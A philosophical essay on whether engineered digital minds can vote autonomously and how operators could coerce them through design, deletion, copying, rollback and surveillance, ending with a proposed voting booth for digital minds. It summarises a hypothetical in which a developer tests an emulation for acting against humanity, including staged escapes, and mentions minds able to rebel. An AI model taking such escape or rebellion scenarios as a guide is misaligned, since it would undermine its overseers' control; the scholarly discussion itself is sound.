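In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) worry that digital minds could soon outnumber humans and, under ordinary democratic principles, take control of taxes and property law. One solution they consider is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve institutions protecting humans and would design later generations to want the same. They therefore ask whether it is permissible to engineer new minds to reliably support certain rights and privileges for existing humans.

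Shulman and Bostrom think the result could be defensible as a compromise. They point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The case looks stronger if the digital minds themselves favour the arrangement, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether "precision-engineering" that approval would be an objectionable way to obtain consent. They compare it with shaping children. Most people accept that families and schools pass on values by teaching, talking and scolding. A plan to instil particular dispositions by altering sperm and eggs would be more controversial, partly because it would bypass the child's own mind and will.

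Shulman and Bostrom point out two differences between digital minds and children, though they do not claim to settle the matter. Parents can accept the default outcome of human reproduction, but programmers may have to give a mind some set of preferences, so they might reasonably choose the set with better consequences. An engineered child might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered ones, making her feel guilty or thwarted, whereas engineers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflict.

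The lack of a default gives creators only limited licence to choose a mind's values. Somebody has to appoint judges, but it doesn't follow that a litigant may choose the judge in his own case. The data-centre company could avoid training its minds about its own taxes, or let someone with no stake in the matter choose the training material. An emulation of a human brain does have an obvious default, which is the values of the person whose brain was scanned.

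A mind without inner conflict may be happier, but it may also vote more reliably as its creator wants. Someone raised to support her family's party can turn against it because she also cares about her wages, her friends or a war. If engineers remove every inclination that might conflict with an installed opinion, they also remove the usual reasons for changing sides. The lack of inner conflict therefore answers concerns about a mind's welfare better than concerns about its vote.

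In their later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs if someone has engineered the consent. They also say that people should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a critical response, goes further, arguing that human ideas of consent and exploitation fit badly when a creator selects the motives that determine what a mind would consent to. In its example, a Senate campaign trains AIs to argue with voters on social media. After the candidate loses, the AIs keep asking for donations, now to fund time-travel research so that people can go back and support him in the election. These AIs are doing what they want, so asking whether they consent would reveal only what the campaign instilled in them.

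### Endorsement on reflection

On a structural account of autonomy, whether a person is autonomous depends on how their desires fit together now, not on where those desires came from. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version in 1971, based on the idea that people have desires about their own desires. One drug addict may hate his craving and wish it would not move him to act, while another is glad of his craving and would renew it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the second addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not resist it, because he wants his craving to move him.

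The company's voter could easily pass this test. It opposes the tax, is glad that it does, and can give sensible arguments about investment and jobs. But a competent company would have installed the approval along with the opinion. Shulman and Bostrom note, in a discussion of welfare, that a digital mind could probably meet a requirement to endorse its own preferences. Requiring the mind to approve of its approval as well would not help, because the company could install that too.

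Gerald Dworkin also treated autonomy as reflecting on one's desires and accepting or changing them. In 1976 he added a condition he called procedural independence, which requires that manipulation or deception has not shaped the reflection itself. The company's voter seems to fail this condition. However, the condition makes autonomy depend on a mind's history again, because nobody can tell from its present structure whether someone else arranged how it reflects.

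Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, argues more fully that people with designed desires can be autonomous. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people from metal or flesh with whatever desires the user selects. One button produces a person who loves mathematics. Petersen supposes that natural selection might, over hundreds of millions of years, produce humans with the same love of mathematics. Nobody would call those humans less autonomous than people today. But the machine could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them. If the evolved person is autonomous and the duplicate is not, autonomy depends on how someone came into existence even when the results are identical, which Petersen finds hard to believe.

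Petersen also thinks that designed people could resist their desires as well as anyone else can. Gandhi reasoned himself out of acting on his hunger, and a designed mathematician could do the same with her craving for theorems, because the ability to reflect on desires is part of being a person. Everyone starts life with desires they did not choose. Petersen suspects that people object to designing desires because they confuse it with brainwashing, which overrides contrary desires that a person already has.

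Petersen's argument suggests a more demanding test than asking a mind whether it approves of its opinions. Someone could give the company's voter strong evidence that the tax would do little harm and pay for something the mind values, then see whether it reconsiders. A mind that keeps its answer whatever the evidence lacks the ability to resist that Petersen relies on. If the mind does reconsider, its vote is at least partly its own judgement. The company may still have chosen how much weight the mind gives to each kind of evidence, and talking to the mind might not reveal this.

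### How the mind acquired its values

Historical accounts of autonomy also consider how a person came to have her desires. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, retells a case from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed and thriving in her own way, but the dean disapproves and has her hypnotised so that her values match Ann's. The two now have much the same psychology, and each would endorse her devotion to work. Most people judge that Ann is autonomous and that Beth's autonomy has suffered badly. If that is right, autonomy cannot depend only on the current structure of a person's psychology.

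In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed asking whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to it. Her answer counts only if she is minimally rational, is not deceiving herself, and is free of influences that prevent her from reflecting. Beth would presumably have resisted. The company's voter is harder to judge because it had no earlier values from which to resist, and if someone describes its training to it now, it may approve of that too. Christman's last condition could rule out this approval, but only if one first decides that the company's design prevents the voter from reflecting.

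According to Bales, Mele distinguishes causing someone to have a desire from compelling her to have it. He seems to accept that a creator compels a being if it implants a desire so deep that the being has no practical means of weakening it. Humans may start with some desires of this kind, such as the desire for food, but they acquire many other desires later. On this view, the company would not compel its voter by giving it a mild initial dislike of the tax, unless no experience or argument could ever shift that dislike.

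These tests work best when creating a mind is clearly distinct from changing one. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe an imaginary emulation, Emma, who shows how unclear that distinction could be. Her developers combine brain scans from thousands of volunteers, and her starting state is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing she resembles a person in a dream, and after about another million she thinks coherently. If the developers set her political values at the beginning, there is nobody to brainwash, but if they wait until the end, Emma is in much the same position as Beth. Bradley and Saad argue that making such a mind's goals match human ones is likely to wrong it. Developers who train an AI system in many stages may not know when their adjustments begin to override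 values the system already has.

A creator can control an election without interfering in how any voter's values form. Suppose a company raises 1,000 minds with varied values, exposes them to every side of a tax debate for years and never interferes. 400 come to oppose the tax and 600 support it. The company then makes 1,000 copies of each opponent and none of the supporters. All 400,000 copies oppose the tax, and each remembers reaching that view freely. It is unclear whether that memory describes the copy's own past. Shulman and Bostrom say that an exact copy might be either a new person or another instance of the original. But if the copies do inherit the originals' histories, their opinions are as much their own as anyone's, and the company has still decided how 400,000 people will vote. A party that paid its sincere supporters to move into a marginal district would be doing something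 similar. Tests based on a voter's history therefore need to be paired with a legal rule about who may create voters.

### The zygote argument with a voter

In Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which arrangement of atoms will bring it about and assembles them into a zygote, a fertilised egg. The zygote grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control, reasons well and can revise his values. He has not been brainwashed, and none of his desires is unshakeable. When the thirty years are up, he deliberates carefully and does what Diana planned.

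With the company in Diana's place, the event is a no vote. The company predicts everything that its mind will read, hear and think for thirty years, and chooses an initial state that will lead it, after fair-minded reflection, to oppose the tax. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Because of how the company created it, the mind does not vote freely.
2. In a deterministic universe, no difference between the mind's origin and an ordinary person's matters to whether each votes freely.
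3. So in a deterministic universe, nobody votes freely.

Anyone who wants to reject the conclusion without rejecting determinism has to deny one of the first two claims. Some philosophers deny the first and hold that Ernie is as free as anyone, since he has every ability an ordinary person has. They grant that Diana's plans are unsettling but say the plans change nothing about him. Petersen's duplicate argument supports the same view. Others deny the second claim and say that a designer's intention to produce a particular act makes the difference. A natural reply is to imagine that lightning struck a memory chip and happened to produce the same initial state as the company's mind. The two minds would think the same thoughts, so it is hard to see why only one of them would be free.

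This dispute may matter less for voting than it seems to. The mind created by lightning and the one created by the company could be equally free and equally responsible for their votes, but only the second one's vote is under a patron's control. If the company had wanted a yes vote, it would have chosen a different initial state and got one. A thousand lightning strikes would produce minds on both sides of the question, while a thousand minds deliberately created by the company would all vote no.

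We can roughly measure a creator's control by how much more likely a mind is to vote no when its creator wants a no vote than when its creator wants a yes vote. For a creator with Diana's foresight, the difference in probability is 1, because the mind always votes as its creator wants. No real company could predict thirty years of a mind's experience, and today's developers can shift a model's political answers only in a broad direction. But a company that controlled what the mind read and could create it shortly before the vote would have much less to predict.

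### Servants, self-respect and open values

Bales argues that creating willing AI servants would impair their autonomy, even under conditions chosen to make servitude look harmless. The servants he imagines are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to act immorally and could leave at any time. They are created wanting to serve, so they have no earlier desires for anyone to overwrite. But all their other desires depend on what some human wants, as when a servant wants to cook because a human wants to eat.

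Bales compares these servants with a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill (1973). Bales thinks the wife has too little respect for her own agency. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (Chomanski 2019) also condemns creating obedient human-level servants, but according to Bales, Chomanski blames obsessiveness for the harm to the wife's autonomy. The difference would matter for voting, because many voters are obsessive about a cause and nobody thinks their votes therefore belong to someone else. Servility better explains what would be wrong with a vote that simply follows someone else's wishes.

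In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) describe Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who endorses the political views of whoever is logged in as his owner. His desires depend on his owner's, but not the reverse. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must too. If someone else logged in on polling day, Jeeves would presumably vote for that person's candidate.

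A company that wants a vote could build either a Robo-Jeeves or a mind with a fixed opinion. A Robo-Jeeves wants whatever the company wants, so it will change its vote as soon as the company changes its policy. If the company instead builds a mind that dislikes hardware taxes, it controls that mind's opinion only once, when creating it. The mind will keep voting against the taxes even if the company later decides that a tax would hurt its rivals more. An election authority might therefore learn something by checking whether a mind's political opinions change when its creator's interests do.

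Bales doubts that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him. He suspects that autonomy can survive design if the creator has the new being's flourishing in mind and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. His argument assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations to others and on her history. He acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial, and a structural theorist could reject them.

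His conclusion would not cover a mind that had friends, hobbies and ambitions of its own but could never vote against its creator. Such a mind would not be a mere servant, and on most accounts its life would be largely autonomous, yet its creator could still control its vote entirely. A mind's general autonomy therefore does not reliably show that its vote is independent, particularly since a creator who cares only about elections has no reason to interfere with anything else.

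Schwitzgebel and Garza propose two policies for AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human. Under the Self-Respect Design Policy, creators should give it an appropriate appreciation of its own value and moral status. Under the Value-Openness Design Policy, an AI able to reflect on its values should have a fair opportunity, over time, to explore other values and perhaps change its mind. They illustrate the second policy with two space probes that gladly sacrifice themselves to study the Sun. Sun Probe wants to do this from its first moment. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other careers and eventually makes the same choice. The two may end up physically and psychologically identical except for their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more autonomous and more fully its own.

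Under the Value-Openness policy, the company would have to give a mind time and access to the other side's arguments before it voted, so the company could not activate one on the morning of the referendum and send it straight to vote. The policy would not reveal whether the company had tested thousands of designs and released only the one that always opposes the tax after reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza also accept that minds with open values would be less useful to their makers and more dangerous to humans, and suggest it might be wiser never to create them. In the draft book *Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel (2026) holds that artificial entities with humanlike moral standing should have both the capacity and the inclination to rebel if mistreated. Such a voter could vote to regulate its creator, which gives companies a reason not to build one.

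### Parents, schools and states

Human voters don't choose their first values either. Parents take children to rallies, schools teach them to respect the constitution, and states decide what the history books contain. If these influences don't disqualify human voters, it may seem unfair to disqualify a digital mind because of its training.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), tried to explain why designing a child's genes differs from bringing her up. Parents who teach a child their values have to talk to her, so she can answer back, and as an adult she can reconsider what they taught her. Parents who select her genes for a purpose give her no chance to reply. Habermas feared that she would be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thought that she and her designers would no longer be equals, because they could never exchange roles.

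A company could build a mind that never felt this loss of authorship, just as it could build one that approved of its opinions. Habermas's point about equality is harder to avoid by design. Citizens in an election are supposed to try to persuade one another as equals, but the company has already settled its minds' opinions without persuading anyone. His point about permanence may apply less to a digital mind's values than to genes, because those values can change after the mind is created. How much that helps depends on whether the mind or its operator decides on the changes.

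Parents often pass on their politics to their children. *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (Jennings and Niemi, 1968) compared American high-school seniors with their parents. About 59% of the students were in the same broad category as their parent (Democrat, Republican or independent), and only 7% had crossed from one party to the other. The Pew Research Center reported in 2023 that 81% of parents who were Republican or leaned Republican had teenagers who did too, compared with 89% for Democratic parents.

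According to Pew's figures, a teenager with a Republican parent is at least 70 percentage points more likely to be Republican than one with a Democratic parent. On the measure of control from the zygote case, a company would score 98 points if its minds voted as it wished 99% of the time, whichever side it favoured. The gap between the two is smaller than one might expect, but the 70 points overstate parents' deliberate influence, because families also share neighbourhoods, churches, incomes and genes. *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification* (Ojeda and Hatemi, 2015) found weaker transmission, with more than half of American children either misperceiving their parents' party or rejecting it.

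The number of people each can influence separates a designer from a parent more clearly than precision does. Even at 70 points, a parent with two children shifts the equivalent of 1.4 votes, and millions of other parents are pulling in other directions. At 98 points, a company with a million minds shifts 980,000 votes in the same direction. Their purposes usually differ as well. Most parents want their children to have good lives and would be glad, or at least willing, to see them think for themselves. Some parents do care mainly about the party, but raising a child for eighteen years is not a practical way to win a referendum, whereas a company might be able to create a voter in minutes.

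Children also meet teachers, friends, employers and spouses whom their parents did not choose, and these people disagree with one another. Niemi and Jennings (1991) followed the high-school seniors into adulthood and found that they increasingly matched their party loyalties to their own policy views, although their parents' influence did not disappear. A digital mind might go through the same process if it had years of experience and varied company before it voted, but it would not if its operator chose everything it read and everyone it met.

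Human upbringing can fail these comparisons too. Bales opens his paper with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the state gives babies of a servile caste electric shocks while showing them flowers, so that they will grow up hating nature and keep the factories busy. That conditioning is precise, serves someone else's purpose, faces no competition and is hard to undo. If such people voted for the government that conditioned them, their votes would be very weak evidence of their own judgement. Real dictatorships that controlled all schools and newspapers have conditioned people in similar ways, though less completely. The comparison with upbringing therefore does not show that designed voters are independent, but it does show that any dependence would not come from their being digital.

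These differences are matters of degree, so there is no exact amount of shaping at which a vote stops being the voter's own. The data-centre company is very different from an ordinary parent in every one of these respects. A university that trained a few dozen minds on a broad library and then left them alone for ten years might be closer to one.

### Many votes, few judgements

Voters can also lack independence in a statistical sense, because their judgements are correlated. This matters if an election is meant partly to find something out, such as whether the tax would reduce employment. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem, which assumes that one of two answers is correct, that every voter has the same chance p of choosing it, and that voters judge independently. If p is greater than 1/2, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the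 number of voters grows. With p = 0.6, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If p is 0.4, perhaps because a creator has misled its minds about the tax, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

When judgements are correlated, extra voters add less information. Suppose n voters make judgements that each have variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The average of their judgements then has variance

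(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m uncorrelated judgements would have variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgements:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 voters with ρ = 0.5, m is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2. Adding more voters hardly raises m, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 1,000 voters | Effective number, 1,000,000 voters |
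|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Correlation between voters is a problem when they agree because they share a mistake, rather than because the evidence is overwhelming. The errors of exact copies with the same information could have a correlation close to 1. Minds that differ in most ways could still make the same mistake about the tax if one company trained them all on the same flawed forecast. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copying an AI whose goals don't refer to itself produces a population of identically motivated agents. Human judgements are correlated too, since people follow parties and watch the same news. If the average correlation among human voters' errors were only 0.01, a million of them would provide no more than about 100 independent judgements.

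The effective number measures how variable the average judgement is, but doesn't determine how often the majority is right. For example, 1,001 minds with p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5 might all share one source of information in half of elections and judge independently in the other half. Their majority would be right about 80% of the time, because it is right 60% of the time when they share a source and almost always when they don't. Alternatively, in every election, each mind might have a 71% chance of adopting a view from one common source and otherwise judge alone. The correlation is again about 0.5, but the majority now nearly always follows the common source, so it is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single mind. An election authority would therefore need to know where the correlation came from as well as how large it was.

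Designed values and correlated judgements often occur together, but either can exist without the other. Suppose engineers make 1,000 emulations of the brain of a woman who formed her opinions over fifty years. Nobody designed her values, but the copies' agreement is worth little more as evidence than her opinion alone. Or suppose a creator gives each of 1,000 minds a political outlook drawn at random from a wide range. The creator designed every mind's values, but the minds' errors may be no more correlated than those of human strangers, and the creator does not control how any particular mind votes.

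A low effective number is a reason not to treat a large majority as strong evidence that the majority is right, but it does not show that the voters have a weaker claim to a vote. Identical twins who always agree get two votes, and so do a couple who read the same newspaper. People vote partly to protect their own interests, and questions about those interests may have no correct answer. If a referendum proposed to let operators halve each mind's running time, 1,000 copies might all vote against it for the same reason. Their votes would amount to only one independent judgement about the policy, but if the copies are separate persons, 1,000 persons would each lose half their running time.

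## What if the operator can delete or restore the voter?

A creator shapes a mind's first values, but an operator can interfere for as long as the mind runs. The operator can delete the mind or restore it to an earlier saved state. Restoring it, known as rollback, erases whatever the mind has thought and learned since. An operator could use these powers to frighten a voter, delete it before it votes, or make it decide again.

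### Deletion as a threat

Suppose, in the obedience model, that a mind values the loss of its existence (L) at 1,000,000 and the loss from voting against its own preference (c) at 10. If disobeying raises the probability of deletion by 0.001 (the monitoring gap), it adds 1,000 to the mind's expected loss, which is 100 times the amount needed to make the mind obey.

An operator may lose almost nothing by carrying out a threat to delete a voter. A Chilean landlord who evicted a good worker had to find a replacement. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a finished copy of the newest version, while humans need nine months to produce a baby. They think economic pressure could lead companies to erase "obsolete" minds very often.

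Routine replacement would also make reprisals hard to detect. Suppose an operator replaces 20% of its obedient minds each month for commercial reasons, and 20.1% of the disobedient ones. That difference of 0.1 percentage points is enough to secure obedience if the minds believe it exists. An investigator relying on statistics would need records of about 1.3 million minds in each group for the difference to reach twice its standard error. They would also have to know how each mind voted, which a secret ballot is meant to prevent.

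Frequent replacement could also weaken the threat of deletion, because a mind that expects to be gone next week however it votes has little to lose. But the operator could offer it another year of life in return for its vote.

### Removing opponents before they vote

An operator that can predict votes can change the result without threatening anyone, by deleting likely opponents. Suppose it runs 1,000 minds, 600 of which oppose its candidate. It tests a copy of each mind, and the copy's vote matches the original's 95% of the time. It deletes every mind whose copy votes against the candidate, which removes 570 opponents and, by mistake, 20 supporters. Of the 410 minds left, 380 support the candidate. If the operator fills the empty places with copies of randomly chosen survivors, support rises from 40% to about 93%.

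The survivors then vote in secret, and nobody has tried to influence them. A threat works only if voters know about it, but selection works best if they don't, since a mind that knew might hide its opinions. A law against intimidating voters might therefore not apply. A human patron who killed 590 tenants would face murder charges regardless of electoral law, but it is unclear whether deleting a digital mind would be a crime. The operator could also get most of the benefit by pausing its opponents until the polls closed instead of deleting them.

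Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an organisation might find emulations it could trust. It would put copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations and observe their software directly. Once it understood their loyalties well, it could make any number of copies from the same saved state. Shulman was thinking mainly of workers, soldiers and police, but an operator could choose voters the same way.

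### Making a voter decide again

Rollback lets an operator work on a single mind instead of choosing among many. The operator gives the mind some news and arguments and watches it decide. If it decides the wrong way, the operator restores it to its earlier state before it can submit a ballot, then tries different material. If a mind decides wrongly 40% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that five in a row will fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. More tries can overcome stronger opposition:

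| Chance of a "wrong" decision on each try | All 5 tries fail | All 20 fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Repeated tries could be quick. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, a day of deliberation would take about 86 seconds, so 100 tries would take less than two and a half hours.

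Firm convictions are a defence against rollback because they make repeated tries less independent. If 40% of minds would vote against the operator whatever they read, and the other 60% never would, a mind chosen at random still has a 40% chance of voting against the operator, but restoring it and repeating the decision won't change its vote. Rollback works best on minds whose decisions depend on what they happened to read beforehand.

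If the operator keeps restoring the mind until it favours the operator's candidate, the mind remembers only the last try. Every article it read may have been accurate, and it may have thought carefully before deciding. An election official who interviewed it would find nothing wrong, because the evidence is in the operator's record of the discarded tries. How badly this distorts the vote depends on what the mind would usually have decided. A mind that favours the operator's candidate on 60% of tries would probably have voted that way anyway, but one that does so on 1% of tries ends up voting against what is, in effect, its settled view.

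An operator could also undo a change of mind long after it happened. Shulman suggests preventing "ideological drift" by replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh copy of the same saved state. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that this could greatly reduce innovation, because copies adapt to their different tasks and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. By the same reasoning, an operator that rolled back its minds to keep them loyal would lose their new skills along with their new opinions. It could limit that loss by erasing only the few hours before the vote.

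Someone could even reset a whole society. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, whoever sets up a virtual environment can program it to return to an earlier state, along with everyone in it, if a new ruler comes to power or a different religion becomes dominant. In a version quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, the environment might block the change instead. Citizens there could vote by perfectly secret ballot and still never remove their government.

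Saved states can protect voters too. Cold Takes notes that the same kind of reset could permanently protect particular human rights. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a mind's earlier saved state review later changes to the mind and approve or veto them. The earlier state might notice that its later self had become strangely devoted to the operator. But it might also veto an opinion the later self had reached by honest reflection. The operator could also influence the result by choosing which earlier state to consult.

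### Emma's treatment

Emma, the imaginary emulation that Bradley and Saad describe, undergoes nearly all of this. Once she can think coherently, her developer, OpenMind, puts her in virtual situations to see whether she would act against humanity. Sometimes the company tricks her into believing she has escaped into the real world and can copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory of the choice, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, so she cannot form plans against it.

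OpenMind also rolls Emma back to make her more productive. For office work, she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. The developers give her values that feel authentic to her, check that these survive betrayal and bereavement, and make her strongly averse to reflecting on them. This stage takes about ten million subjective years for Emma but less than two years in the outside world. After further tests on groups of copies, OpenMind puts her on sale, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

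Bradley and Saad do not present this as a forecast. They use it to argue that making such a mind safe could easily wrong it in many ways, including the following:

- **Destruction.** OpenMind deletes many copies of Emma entirely, and Bradley and Saad regard these as distinct persons. The company could plead self-defence, but it deleted many of them while they were too confused to threaten anyone. Deleting the others resembles assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could be used to cause a catastrophe. OpenMind also created the danger itself.
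- **Brainwashing.** When Emma begins to think that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. This bypasses the way she would normally form beliefs.
- **Surveillance.** OpenMind constantly monitors Emma's thoughts, usually without her knowledge. It might shape her so that she would agree to this if she knew, but her agreement would then rest on earlier deception and brainwashing.

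Emma has no vote, so applying these arguments to elections is an inference. The brainwashing argument applies most directly, because the belief that OpenMind deletes is political. If Emma could vote, she would do so without an opinion that she had once reached herself, and she would not know that she had ever held it.

The argument about destruction concerns a serious wrong that isn't specific to elections. An operator that deleted 590 minds at random would wrong them as badly as one that deleted its opponents, but it wouldn't be trying to change the result. An operator that paused its opponents for one day would do each of them much less harm and could still decide the election. It would also wrong the voters on other hosts whose candidate lost as a result, even if the paused minds turned out not to be conscious.

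Secret surveillance cannot frighten Emma, because she does not know about it, but it gives OpenMind the information it needs to choose which copies to keep. Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind could also leave her unsure whether she is still in a test. A voter with that doubt might obey without any sign that the operator was watching. If it thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that its ballot was staged and that the operator would delete the voter for a wrong answer, the monitoring gap would be about 0.001, which is enough to make it obey.

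Consent does not solve the problem either. Bradley and Saad say that OpenMind would need Emma's consent to the process that makes her willing to consent. Her consent should also be informed, which is hard to achieve while the company is deceiving her, and she may no longer agree to the process after each stage changes her. A mind that had agreed to political rollbacks would raise the same difficulties, particularly if the operator could roll it back for refusing.

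### A power the operator never uses

Suppose an operator could delete any of its minds but has never deleted one and has no plans to. In the obedience model, a mind that is certain of this has nothing to fear and votes as it likes. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) draws on the republican account of freedom, which implies that the mind is still not free. In this tradition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political liberty means non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave can live as he wants only because the master allows it.

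On this account, an operator's unchecked power to delete a voter makes the voter unfree even if the operator never uses or mentions that power. The difference from the obedience model matters in practice because few minds could be certain about the future. A company can go bankrupt or change management, and its next owner may be less kind. If a mind's memories of its votes will still exist then, it may think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a later owner will search them and delete minds that voted the wrong way. That again gives a gap of 0.001, and the mind may start voting to please a future owner.

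One objection is that nobody would be free by this standard. A surgeon can kill an anaesthetised patient, and any government with an army could kill most of its citizens. Everyone has to depend on people who could kill them, so it seems odd to single out digital minds.

Republicans can reply that domination requires more than the ability to do harm. emptywheel's *Freedom And Equality* summarizes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that a person has republican freedom if she is not subject to another's "arbitrary and unaccountable will". A surgeon is able to kill a patient but would have to answer to colleagues, a coroner and a court, and patients can usually choose another surgeon. Law could check an operator's power in similar ways, for instance by limiting deletion and giving minds a right to move to another host.

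The reply answers the objection, but the law it relies on would be hard to enforce. A surgeon who kills a patient does so in front of witnesses and leaves a body, while an operator may act inside a computer that nobody else can see. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector with full access, which would report only whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection. Such an inspector could look for reprisals without revealing anyone's vote, provided that voters trusted whoever had built it. This check would be weakest where the government was the operator.

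Unlike a murdered human, a deleted digital mind could be restored from a backup. Suppose an independent body kept backups and could restore 99.9% of the minds that operators had unlawfully deleted. If a mind didn't care about the interruption, its expected loss from a deletion would fall from 1,000,000 to 1,000. With c still at 10, a monitoring gap of 0.001 would no longer make it obey. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups fully solve the problem of wrongful destruction. They ask how often a company should save a mind's state, and what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups. A mind restored from a year-old backup would also lose that year.

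### When other copies survive

If an operator deletes one member of a group of copies of the same mind (sometimes called a copy clan) while the rest carry on, it is unclear how much that member loses. Shulman notes that on views of survival that emphasise psychological similarity, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before may be no worse than forgetting a night out. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. But the survey concerned a person's successor, so it is weaker evidence about a copy that has been living separately.

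A mind that regards its deletion as the loss of one day might put L at 5. Since 5 is less than 10, it would vote its own way even if the operator saw every ballot and deleted every dissenter. Clan membership could protect such a voter better than a secret ballot would. The protection would fade as the copies' lives diverged, because a copy that had spent twenty years with its own friends and work would lose far more than a day.

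The operator could respond by threatening the whole clan. If the mind valued the clan at 1,000,000, the original calculation would apply again. This threat is harder to believe, because an operator that carried it out would lose every copy of a useful mind, including the obedient ones. The operator also could not fully carry it out if some of the copies were running on another company's hardware. Pettit's concern would remain even if the clan survived. He accepts that domination matters only insofar as individual natural persons are its victims. He was discussing human beings, but if each copy counts as a person, an operator can dominate one of them even if the rest are safe.

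Some digital minds might not object to being deleted. Shulman compares them to a soldier willing to die for her country, who might die a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Bostrom and Shulman warn that such minds would undermine legal systems that rely on deterring individuals, and suggest that governments might have to aim penalties at the group's goals or at the minds' creators.

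A patron could do the same. Suppose a mind cares only about protecting forests and thinks its vote has a one in a million chance of deciding an election worth 10,000,000 to that cause. Its expected loss from voting against its preference is 10. If the operator threatens to pay for clearing a forest that the mind values at 1,000,000, a monitoring gap of 0.001 is enough to secure its vote, just as it was for a mind that feared deletion. A mind devoted to a cause may even be easier to blackmail than a selfish one, because the operator can threaten things far beyond the mind's own hardware.

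A mind would be immune to threats only if it cared about nothing the operator could affect. Even then, the operator could delete it before the election or repeatedly restore it to an earlier state until it decided differently, because neither method depends on what the mind fears.

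## Can encryption or independent hardware hide a mind from its operator?

An operator can read, copy, restore or delete a digital mind because the mind runs on the operator's hardware. The mind could escape some of these powers by voting on an independent host, which is hardware outside the operator's control. It could also stay on the operator's hardware and think inside a protected part of the processor or in encrypted form. Engineers have tried both protected processors and encryption on language models. Nobody has built a voting booth for a digital mind, so the procedure below is an inference from human voting booths and from proposals about digital minds.

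### A voting booth for a digital mind

Bostrom and Shulman hold that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in surviving, and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. An election authority could then take a digital voter through six steps:

1. The operator pauses the mind and saves its state. The authority and the operator each record a fingerprint of that state, a short code that would change if anyone altered it.
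2. The operator sends the state to the independent host, where it can no longer watch the mind think. The host issues a new voting credential, so the operator never sees the secret that a coercion-resistant system needs the voter to have.
3. The mind deliberates on the host. It reads material that the operator did not choose and cannot see, which makes test copies on the operator's hardware a less reliable guide to its vote.
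4. The mind encrypts its choice, and the host mixes the ballot with those of many other voters. Every mind submits a ballot, even if it is blank, so the operator cannot tell which of them abstained.
5. The host erases the memory of voting by restoring the state saved in step 1. It also destroys the credential and the random numbers that encrypted the ballot, because Keeler and Smyth point out that such numbers can prove how someone voted.
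6. The host returns the mind, and the operator checks the fingerprint to confirm that nothing has changed.

A digital mind needs a stricter booth than a human does. Merino and colleagues ban devices from their registration booth because a coercer could order the voter to record the session. They also rely on people being unable to do complex cryptography in their heads. A digital mind can record the session without a device and might find the cryptography easy.

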